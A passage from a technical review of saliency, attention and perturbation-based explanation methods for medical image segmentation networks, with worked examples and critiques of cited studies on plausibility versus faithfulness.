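$$L_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\left[\mathrm{Pool}\left(\frac{\partial S_T}{\partial A^k}\right)\right]_u A^k_u\right)$$

Pool divides the grid of derivatives into windows and replaces each window with its mean or its maximum. Up stretches the result back to the original grid. The formula is HiResCAM with a target set when the window is one cell, and Seg-Grad-CAM when Pool takes the mean and the window is as large as the feature map. In the four-cell example, mean pooling over windows of two cells turns the derivatives (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the heat map becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0). The irrelevant lesion stays dark as long as it lies in a different window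 from the target.

Hasany and colleagues applied the method to the bottlenecks of three networks. One segmented everyday photographs, and the other two, a U-Net and a transformer-based network called UNETR, segmented organs on abdominal CT. They compared the results with RISE, a gradient-free method that repeatedly hides random parts of the image (2,000 times in their experiments) and gives more heat to the parts that tend to be visible when the mask in the region of interest stays the same. From two photographs and two CT slices, one showing part of a stomach and the other part of a liver, they judged by eye that Seg-XRes-CAM agrees with RISE better than Seg-Grad-CAM does.

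They also ran a small check on two of the photographs. They kept only the part of the image where the heat exceeded 0.2, blacked out the rest, and calculated the Dice score between the network's new mask and its original one in the region of interest. Max pooling gave higher Dice scores than mean pooling, which failed completely in one case. But the max-pooled maps also kept more of the image, and a network given more of an image will usually reproduce more of its original mask. A fair comparison would have kept the same area for both.

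The method's developers acknowledge that the highlighted regions tend to be too small for the network to reproduce its mask from them alone, and that the user has to choose a layer, a pooling method and a window size. Each choice changes the heat map, and the method gives no way to tell which is right.

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, proposed Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, which uses the Seg-Grad-CAM formula without pooling. They trained U-Nets on street scenes, panoramic dental X-rays and CT slices of kidneys with tumours. In their medical examples, Seg-Grad-CAM's heat bore no clear relation to the target structure, while the new method put the heat around the wisdom tooth, kidney or tumour. They call the new maps more accurate.

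All of this evidence comes from looking at examples. A map that closely follows the tooth is more accurate only if the network used the tooth and little else. It may not have, since networks couldn't detect some lesions without several millimetres of surrounding tissue. Rheude and colleagues leave quantitative tests to future work. They also report that the method can't explain every segmentation, and that wrongly labelled pixels, the cases an engineer most wants explained, lead to less explainable maps.

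The case for elementwise multiplication over averaging is still a good one, but it comes from the algebra. The pictures add little to it.

### Choosing a layer

An analyst can compute any of these maps at any layer that has feature maps, and the choice of layer greatly changes the result. Vinogradova and colleagues found edge-like patterns in the first layers of the encoder and considered the bottleneck the most informative. From the bottleneck to the end of the decoder, the heat maps increasingly resembled the class's logits and the predicted mask.

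The last step of the decoder shows why. A U-Net typically computes the logit of each pixel $u$ from the features at that same pixel:

$$a_u = \sum_k w_k A^k_u + b$$

The derivative of $S_T$ with respect to $A^k_u$ is therefore $w_k$ if $u$ is in the target set and zero if it isn't. Averaging over all $N$ pixels gives the weight $\alpha_k = w_k |T| / N$, where $|T|$ is the number of pixels in the target set, and Seg-Grad-CAM becomes

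$$L_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{|T|}{N}\,(a_u - b)\right)$$

This is the network's own logit map, shifted by a constant and scaled. The target set appears only in the factor $|T|/N$, which disappears when the software rescales the map, so a single pixel in one lesion would give the same picture as all the pixels of ten lesions. Elementwise multiplication does depend on the target set here, but the result is just as uninformative. It equals the shifted logit inside the target set and zero outside, so it highlights the region that the analyst selected.

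A map from this layer would cover the liver even if the network had located the liver using a line of text in the corner of the scan, and it would look more convincing than a map from the bottleneck. A paper that presents a heat map highlighting the organ as evidence needs to name the layer, and readers should be suspicious of a Grad-CAM map that follows the outline of the mask too closely.

Bottleneck maps avoid this problem but have lower resolution. In the 512-pixel example, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and a lesion 6 pixels wide fills about 14% of that area. If one cell is hot and its neighbours are cold, the usual enlargement by linear interpolation turns it into a blurred spot about 32 pixels wide, centred on the cell. The lesion may be several pixels away from that centre. Two small lesions in the same cell share one spot, and no choice of target set can separate them.

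The smooth edges of the spot come from the interpolation and don't mark where the evidence ends. In a U-Net with two 3 × 3 filters at each level of the encoder, a bottleneck cell after four halvings depends on an area of 140 × 140 pixels, but its heat appears only in the middle of that area. The map would look the same whether the evidence came from the lesion in the centre or from a vessel 60 pixels away.

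The loss of resolution is worse in 3D. Halving the resolution four times would reduce the input cubes of Spagnolo's networks, which are 96 voxels wide, to 6 × 6 × 6 cells. Each cell would have a volume of 4,096 mm³, about 44 times that of the average lesion in the test set. Rheude and colleagues warn that their method fails when the deepest feature map is too small, a particular risk with 3D scans because researchers often shrink them to fit into a graphics card's memory. For small lesions, a gradient map at the scan's resolution may be noisy, but it can highlight an area as small as the lesion.

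### Attention gates

In segmentation networks, attention weights come from two quite different components, gates and self-attention.

Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues (2018), in *Attention U-Net*, added gates to the skip connections of a U-Net. At each location $i$, a gate combines the encoder's features $x_i$ with features $g_i$ from a coarser level, which reflect more of the surroundings, and computes a coefficient between 0 and 1:

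$$\alpha_i = \sigma\left(\psi^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_x x_i + W_g g_i + b_g) + b_\psi\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $W_x$, $W_g$, $\psi$, $b_g$ and $b_\psi$ are learned. The decoder receives $\hat{x}_i$ in place of $x_i$. A coefficient near 0 suppresses the skip connection's features at that location, and a coefficient near 1 passes them through almost unchanged. The gates compute their coefficients on a coarser grid than the features they scale, so these maps are also interpolated to their final size.

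Oktay and colleagues trained the network to segment the pancreas, spleen and kidneys on abdominal CT. The gates raised the average Dice score for the pancreas from 0.814 to 0.840 with 120 training scans, and from 0.741 to 0.767 with 30. The gain came from finding more of the pancreas, since precision hardly changed. They also displayed the coefficients at several points during training and judged the changes by eye. At first the gates let everything through. Later the high values gathered around the organs, roughly at the coarse levels and more sharply at the fine ones.

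Unlike the values in some heat maps, the coefficients are quantities the network actually uses. But a low coefficient doesn't make a location irrelevant. Information from that location can still reach the mask through the bottleneck, which has no gate, and through the first skip connection, which Oktay and colleagues also left ungated. It can also affect the gates at other locations through the coarser features. And because each coefficient multiplies a feature value, a coefficient of 0.1 on a value of 20 passes on more than a coefficient of 0.9 on a value of 1.

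A network may also have gates that it barely needs. In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) built a U-Net with attention gates and a transformer at the bottleneck to segment foot ulcers in photographs. It reached a Dice score of 0.80. Leaving out either the gates or the transformer made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The complete network may still depend on both, since a network without gates can learn to do the job another way. But a picture of the gates is unlikely to show the main reason the network finds the ulcer.

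### Self-attention and what the weights leave out

A transformer divides an image, or a grid of features, into patches and describes each with a list of numbers, a vector. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch by mixing in information from all the others:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much patch $i$ draws on patch $j$. The layer multiplies this weight by $f(x_j)$, a transformed version of patch $j$'s vector, but an attention map omits $f(x_j)$. The weights are therefore not percentages of importance, even though they are positive and add up to 1 for each patch.

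Suppose a patch at the edge of a tumour gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch of fat and 0.1 to a patch inside the tumour. If the transformed values are 0.1 for the fat patch and 5 for the tumour patch, the fat patch contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the tumour patch contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attention map would show the fat patch as nine times more important, although about 85% of the result came from the tumour patch.

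This happens in practice, at least in language models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a text transformer. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, and that changing these weights had no effect on its predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vectors as well as the weights. The separator's vectors were short, and tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, another language model, vectors with low weights can be much longer than those with high weights. A scan has no separator, but image transformers use the same arithmetic, so a large weight need not mean a large contribution there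 either.

The analyst also has to choose which attention weights to show. The transformer of Asare and colleagues treats its 24 × 24 bottleneck as 576 patches. It has six layers, each with eight attention heads (parallel sets of weights), and every head has a weight for each pair of patches. That makes 6 × 8 × 576 × 576, or nearly 16 million, weights for one photograph. Transformers that classify images often have an extra element, the class token, which gathers information for the final decision, and researchers usually display its weights in the last layer. A segmentation network like this one has no class token, so the analyst has to pick a patch or average over many, which is much like choosing a target set.

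The weights in the last layer have another defect. By then each patch already contains information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W_l$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ because each patch also keeps its old content, and multiply the layers together:

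$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose a model has two layers and three patches, A, B and C. In layer 1, A attends only to itself and B attends only to C. In layer 2, A attends only to B. The last layer's weights for A therefore show only B. Attention rollout gives 0.5 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.25 to C, so it includes the information that reached A from C through B.

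To test this, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small language model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and measured how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each word. On 2,000 sentences, the last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. For a second model, which judged whether a text was positive or negative, they compared the weights with input gradients. The correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution with rollout because it makes many simplifying assumptions. It fixes the share of old content at one half in every layer and still ignores the size of the vectors.

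Rollout maps also don't depend on the class. For a network that segments both the liver and the spleen, rollout would produce the same map for either organ, as long as the analyst started from the same patches. Gradient attention rollout makes the map class-specific by multiplying the attention weights by the derivatives of a chosen class score before combining the layers.

### Attention maps in medical transformers

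Recent comparisons on medical images mostly involve classifiers. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers (ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin). The networks classified blood cells into eight types, or breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. For each heat map, Barekatain and Glocker deleted the most highlighted pixels step by step and recorded how fast the class probability fell. They also added the most highlighted pixels to a blank or blurred image and recorded how fast the probability rose. A good map should make the probability fall quickly in the first test (a low deletion score) and rise quickly in the second (a high insertion score). The tests used 520 blood cell images and 117 ultrasound images.

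| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
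| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM beats rollout in 10 of Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, loses in five and ties in one. These results don't support their claim that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout across all four networks. On deletion the two methods are level, with rollout ahead for ViT and Swin on both kinds of image. Some of the gaps are only 0.02, and the paper gives no error margins for the scores.

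Grad-CAM worked best on DINO, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. DINO was also the least accurate of the four networks on blood cells and the second least accurate on ultrasound. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.27 on one network and 0.82 on another that did the same task, so a good result on one transformer is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained four versions of a ViT, with different starting weights, on each of four tasks: finding colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities in bone X-rays. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per task, and a map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the box. The class token's attention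 map had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM in 14 of 16 comparisons. On breast MRI, Grad-CAM hit 0% to 12% of the tumours, while the attention maps hit 18% to 52%.

Chung and colleagues also included a method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) that combines gradients with relevance scores it passes back through the layers. Its maps overlapped best with the boxes in most cases, and they recommend it over plain attention maps.

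The two studies measured different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. Barekatain and Glocker measured how the output changed when they altered the highlighted pixels. Chung and colleagues measured whether the heat fell where a doctor expected it. A miss could mean that the map was wrong, or that it was right and the network had used something outside the box. The polyp results show how hard it is to tell which. Two versions of the network classified the images with almost the same accuracy, 99.7% and 99.6%, yet the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box in 36% of images for one and 96% for the other. Either the version with 36% found polyps without relying much on the polyp itself, or its attention map was a poor guide to what it used.

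Asare and colleagues made a similar comparison on a segmentation network. 87% of Grad-CAM's heat fell on the ulcer, compared with 10% of attention rollout's, but a map taken late enough in a decoder would score well on this measure regardless of what the network had relied on. When they tested faithfulness on 200 images, rollout did better (p = 0.038).

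## Plausible maps and faithful maps

The heat that Asare and colleagues measured on the foot ulcers indicates plausibility. Their other test, on which attention rollout did better, measured a different property, faithfulness.

### Two different properties

Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a human expects to see. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of pneumonia, where a plausible heat map highlights the parts of the lungs in which a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Researchers usually measure plausibility against an expert's mask $G$. One measure is the share of the heat that falls inside it, where $M_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$:

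$$\frac{\sum_{i \in G} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Faithfulness is how well a map agrees with what actually changes the network's output. Poolpol and colleagues define it strictly: a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. To find these regions, someone has to alter the scan and run the network again. If $x^{(R)}$ is the scan with region $R$ altered, and $S_T$ is the summed logit of a fixed target set, the effect of the region is

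$$\Delta_R = S_T(x) - S_T(x^{(R)})$$

A faithful map gives high values to regions that strongly affect the network's output and values near zero to regions that barely affect it. The formula for faithfulness doesn't use the expert's mask, whereas plausibility is calculated from only the map and that mask.

Suppose a network outlines a nodule on an ultrasound image, and the sonographer has left a caliper mark beside it. Removing the mark lowers the summed logit from 100 to 20, while smoothing away the nodule's texture lowers it only to 95. A saliency map that highlights the nodule is therefore plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the caliper mark, which looks implausible because the mark is not part of the nodule.

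Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in practice. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an extra objective that rewarded a match between the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped image and the original image's map, cropped or flipped in the same way. The map's brightest pixel fell on the tumour in 36% of test images with the second version, up from 27% with the first, and the share of heat on the tumour rose from 11% to 18%.

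The new version produced more plausible maps, but there is no good evidence that they are more faithful. It scored better than the old version on one faithfulness test (0.78 against 0.73), worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and the same on a third (0.57). Akter and colleagues used a single random seed, and the differences are no larger than the variation between test folds.

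### The mask as its own explanation

Someone could submit the network's predicted mask as the explanation for that mask, with a value of 1 at every pixel inside it and 0 elsewhere. If the segmentation is perfect, this map overlaps the lesion perfectly. If the network marks 80 pixels and 72 of them are tumour, 72 / 80 = 90% of the heat falls on the tumour, slightly more than Grad-CAM's share on the foot ulcers.

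Neither the submitted map nor its overlap score can show what evidence the network used to draw the mask. Two ultrasound networks that draw the same outline get the same map and the same score, even if one uses the nodule's texture and the other uses the caliper mark.

The mask probably marks at least some of the pixels that influence the network, since pixels in a tumour influence almost any network that outlines tumours. But this was just as likely before anyone made the map. The mask also omits any surroundings that the network needs, such as the tissue around multiple sclerosis lesions.

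Overlap between a saliency map and a tumour is better evidence of faithfulness for a classifier than for a segmentation network. A classifier learns from labels such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and its output contains no location. If its map lands on the tumour much more often than chance would predict, the network has probably singled out that area. A segmentation network learns from masks, and the analyst usually chooses a target set of output pixels that already lies on the tumour. Nearby input pixels also tend to have the most routes to an output pixel, so some saliency will probably appear around the target set even if the decisive evidence is elsewhere.

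Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier's saliency map highlights the tumour 90% of the time if the network uses the tumour, and 30% of the time if it uses something else. By Bayes' rule, someone who is initially 50% confident that the network uses the tumour should be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75% confident after seeing it highlighted. If the figures for a segmentation network are 95% and 85%, the same observation raises their confidence from 50% to only 53%.

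This is a problem for some current advice. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanation methods in medical imaging, recommends that at least two radiologists validate the plausibility of explanations before high-stakes clinical use, such as brain tumour segmentation. But two radiologists would probably also approve the predicted mask if the segmentation was good.

### The overlap argument

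The papers on liver and polyp segmentation reason from heat on the organ or the polyp to what the network uses. For a tumour, the argument is: "The map marks the tumour, so the network uses the tumour." Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The heat lies on the tumour, and more so than the usual position of tumours would explain.
2. The heat shows which pixels influence the output.
3. Those pixels influence the output because they show a tumour.
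4. Nothing else in the scan matters much.

Someone who claims only that the tumour plays some part can drop the last premise. But a clinician who wants reassurance that the network isn't relying on a shortcut needs all four.

Most of the measurements that bear on these premises come from classifiers.

### Whether the heat lies on the lesion

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two chest X-ray classifiers. One detected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and had 1,068 test images, and the other detected pneumonia and had 1,486. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every pixel in the diseased area above every pixel outside it.

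They also scored two alternatives. The first was a network trained to locate the disease directly (a U-Net for pneumothorax and RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia). The second was a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the expert markings in the training and validation data.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
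| Average of the expert markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions, was the only method that clearly beat the average picture. The average picture uses neither the patient's scan nor the classifier, so if a method can't beat it, even a fair amount of overlap may only reflect where the disease usually occurs.

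A study using CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines, compared saliency methods with humans. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew outlines for comparison. The best combination of method and classifier, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet, had an IoU on average 24% lower than the three radiologists', and its brightest point fell on the finding 29% less often. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, and its IoU for lung lesions was 76% lower. But for collapsed lung (atelectasis) and for lung filled with fluid or other material (consolidation), it had a higher IoU than the radiologists.

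The results for tubes, pacemakers and other support devices are harder to interpret. The classifier detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on the device only 36% of the time. Either the classifier used something other than the device, or Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. The CheXlocalize team acknowledged that low overlap can't be used to tell which.

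Later results are mixed. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from 3D classifiers. Of these, 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. By contrast, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed three tests. Their maps overlapped the disease more than they overlapped shifted or randomly placed boxes, the maps agreed with radiologists' outlines, and hiding the hottest patches changed the output. Every vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) in the study failed at least one test. So some classifiers produce maps that are both plausible and faithful, but each classifier has to be checked.

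### Whether the heat shows what influences the output

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and compares each new map with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses can't explain how the network links a scan to a diagnosis.

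These tests used classifiers of photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps even with random weights. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. The edges in Wickstrøm's polyp maps may therefore also come from the image rather than from what the network learned.

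The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers, although the signs of the values became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once. Someone who looked only at absolute values could have mistaken a map of a largely random network for a reasonable explanation.

Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on their X-ray classifiers, and several methods did the opposite of what one would expect:

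| Method | Photographs and other non-medical images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

The pass mark may explain part of this. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps of the same X-ray before and after randomising the network were less alike than its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps that trace their edges probably do too, which would make the test easy for guided backpropagation to pass. Plain gradient maps are speckled, and those of two X-rays may already differ so much that randomising the network can hardly produce a larger difference.

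XRAI had the most plausible maps in the study but failed the weight test on both diseases. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers for bone and joint conditions, and there XRAI and integrated gradients both passed the test of sensitivity to the network. No method met all four of that paper's criteria. Its overall conclusion agrees with that of Arun and colleagues, but a method that passes or fails on one task evidently may not do the same on another.

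Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight test itself has flaws. Maps score better on it the more they change, and pure noise changes completely every time. They proved that a map with uncorrelated pixels scores close to the best possible on the usual similarity measure. Guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

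They also randomised a single layer in a classifier with skip connections and found that the output scores stayed much the same. A faithful map should then change little too, so it would score worse on the weight test. U-Nets have a different kind of skip connection, but it also carries information around inner layers, so randomising only the bottleneck could cause a similar problem.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects. For segmentation, a pass would prove little, because the predicted mask explains nothing but would easily pass the weight test, since a U-Net with random weights draws a meaningless mask. The mask would also do well on the other criteria of Arun and colleagues, and could outscore every saliency method in their study. They used a U-Net's output as the high standard for locating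 a pneumothorax and for repeatability, the similarity between the results of separately trained networks. Two U-Nets scored 0.976 out of 1 for repeatability, although much of that probably comes from the blank background, while the best saliency method scored 0.643.

A more direct check is whether the map changes when the output does. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers made subtle changes to chest X-rays and measured the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the test. The best of seven methods reached a correlation of only 0.25 when they designed the changes to alter the prediction, and the best correlation was 0.12 when they designed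 the changes to alter the map. They also lowered the accuracy of a commercial prototype (its AUROC fell by 8.6%) without affecting its saliency maps. The images were deliberately altered, so the correlations might be higher for ordinary differences between patients.

### Maps that disagree and maps that someone has manipulated

If two methods that are supposed to show the same kind of influence give different maps for the same network and image, at least one of the maps must be incomplete or wrong. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared several methods on an image classifier. For everyday photographs, the IoU between maps from Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that perturbs patches of the image and records the effect on the output, was often below 0.4. They found more disagreement on polyp images, but show this only with examples. Their paper relates to segmentation only because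 other researchers use such maps to train segmentation networks.

How bad is an IoU of 0.4? For two maps $A$ and $B$, after thresholding, the quantity 1 − IoU is a distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If $T$ is the true set of influential pixels, then

$$(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,T)) + (1 - \mathrm{IoU}(T,B)) \ge 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,B)$$

If the two maps have an IoU of 0.4 with each other, the right-hand side is 0.6, so at least one map has an IoU of 0.7 or less with the truth. Both maps could still be fairly good, but they can't both be excellent. Agreement proves less than disagreement, because two methods can make the same mistake. Somani and Prasad therefore treat agreement as a sign of stability, not as ground truth.

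In his doctoral dissertation, *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, Gipiškis (2025) demonstrated that an attacker can alter an image so that a segmentation network's saliency map shows an arbitrary pattern. He used images of peaches and images taken by drones, not medical scans.

A manipulated gradient map can still be mathematically correct. It shows the true derivatives at the altered image, and derivatives can differ greatly between images that look alike. But it no longer shows what the network generally relies on. Most hospitals needn't worry about attackers manipulating heat maps. Manipulation matters more if a company submits a few attractive maps as evidence that its product is safe, since a reviewer can't tell from the maps alone whether someone has tampered with them.

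### What a faithful map leaves open

Even when a saliency map highlights the tumour and correctly marks pixels that influence the output, it doesn't show which property of those pixels matters. The network might use the tumour's texture, its brightness, its position in the organ, or a metal clip left in it during a biopsy.

Spagnolo and colleagues copied a lesion to different places, and the U-Net detected it in white matter but missed it outside the skull. The lesion's own pixels were identical in both places, so they can't have been the whole reason for the detection.

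The brain tumour images that Akter and colleagues used have a similar weakness. Earlier work that they cite showed that tumour type can be partly predicted from other information, including the anatomy and the choice of slice. A classifier could rely partly on the tumour, so that heat there is faithful, and still get much of its accuracy from these other cues. A strictly faithful map would have to highlight them too, but some, such as the choice of slice, may be spread across the whole image, which a heat map cannot show well.

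### When an implausible map is useful

A defender of saliency maps can accept all this and reply that the maps are meant to find a network's faults, not to provide reassurance. A map might reveal, for example, that a network recognises sky by the trees next to it.

A saliency map that highlights a line of text in the corner of a scan can be much stronger evidence of what the network uses than one that highlights the tumour, because highlighted text is hard to explain if the network uses only the tumour. A false alarm also does less harm, since it wastes an engineer's afternoon, whereas false reassurance leaves a shortcut in a network that doctors use.

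Heat in an odd place is less informative if the method often puts it there anyway. Akter and colleagues' first classifier was about 95% accurate for pituitary tumours, yet the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in only 7% of images. An engineer would learn almost nothing new from one more map with heat elsewhere. They don't claim to know whether the classifier or the map was at fault. The CheXlocalize team describes a "nightmare scenario" in which someone rejects a sound network because of a bad map.

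An implausible map is therefore most useful when the method rarely puts heat outside the target for networks known to be sound, and when the heat lies on something specific, such as a caliper mark, that an engineer can remove to see whether the mask changes. Heat a few millimetres outside the lesion is not suspicious, because a segmentation network may properly need that tissue. If the heat lies where no pixel can affect the target set, as can happen with Seg-Grad-CAM, the fault is in the map.

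A saliency map can get a low overlap score even when it faithfully shows what the model relies on. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the area that the expert marked. A map that highlights the tube would then score poorly for localisation, although it might be very useful to a hospital because it would reveal the classifier's error.

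## Testing a map by changing the scan

If a saliency map highlights a chest tube, an engineer can check it by erasing the tube from the image and running the network again. If the output changes, the network was using the tube and the map was right. Deletion and insertion tests apply this experiment to a whole map, starting with the pixels it ranks highest. They come from work on classifiers and need some changes to work for segmentation networks.

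### Deletion and insertion step by step

For a classifier, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their average value on the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with something uninformative, such as plain grey, then run the network and record the probability of the original class.
3. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until nothing is left of the image.
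4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed and compute the area under the curve.

*Soft-CAM* (2025) removes patches of 33 × 33 pixels when testing medical classifiers, while Poolpol and colleagues record the result after every 5% of the image is removed. Removing parts of the image in the order given by a good map makes the probability fall early, so the area under the probability curve is small. If the probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area is 0.30. If a random order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 instead, the area is 0.60.

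An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good map gives a large area under the probability curve. Insertion and deletion tests can disagree about the same map. If either lung alone is enough for a classifier to detect a disease, deleting the left lung doesn't change the predicted probability, but inserting the left lung into a blank image restores it fully.

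Both tests check only the order of the patches. Two maps that rank the patches identically get the same score, even if the top patch is a hundred times brighter than the next in one map and nearly equal to it in the other. The score also depends on the network and on the replacement, so an area of 0.30 means little unless it is compared with the area from the same test with the patches in random order.

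A segmentation network outputs a probability for each pixel, so the analyst has to choose a summary measure to track. This can be the summed logits or average probability of a target set of pixels, or the Dice score between the new mask and the original one. The target set has to stay fixed. If it were updated to match each new mask, a lesion could shrink from 100 pixels to 10 confident ones while its average probability stayed above 0.9, and the deletion would seem to have had no effect. The Dice score changes only when a pixel switches class, so every probability in a lesion could fall from 0.99 to 0.55 and the score would still be 1.

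### Deleting the lesion deletes its mask

Painting over a liver lesion makes any sound network stop marking it, whatever the saliency map looks like. A map with its highest values on the lesion will therefore get an excellent deletion score, and so will the predicted mask if it is used as a saliency map. The test would detect a network that kept outlining a lesion after its removal, but it can't show what else in the scan a sound network needs to find the lesion.

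Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*. They trained an nnU-Net on whole-body CT from 32 patients to outline the lymph nodes and spleen, and tested it on 8 others. Their method, KernelSHAP, divides the area around a chosen part of the mask into units, removes 1,000 or 2,000 different combinations of units, and fits a linear model that gives each unit a share of the effect. It doesn't use gradients, and each case took between one and two and a half hours. They then removed the units in order of importance and measured the average fall in the Dice score.

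Brioso and colleagues removed parts of the scan and measured the average fall in the Dice score, which can be at most 1. The score fell by 0.20 with whole organs as units, 0.26 with blocks cut along organ boundaries, and 0.99 with regular blocks that ignored anatomy. With the regular blocks, the mask must have vanished almost as soon as removal began. Brioso and colleagues explain that regular blocks seem far better because they cover more of the scan and often overlap the target, so that they "contain the answer". They conclude that these scores don't allow a fair comparison between different kinds of unit.

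For a segmentation map, the informative changes to the scan are those outside the structure being segmented. If the lesion stays intact but its mask changes when someone alters the tissue 10 mm away or a mark in the corner, the network was using that tissue or mark.

### Keeping the structure and changing the rest

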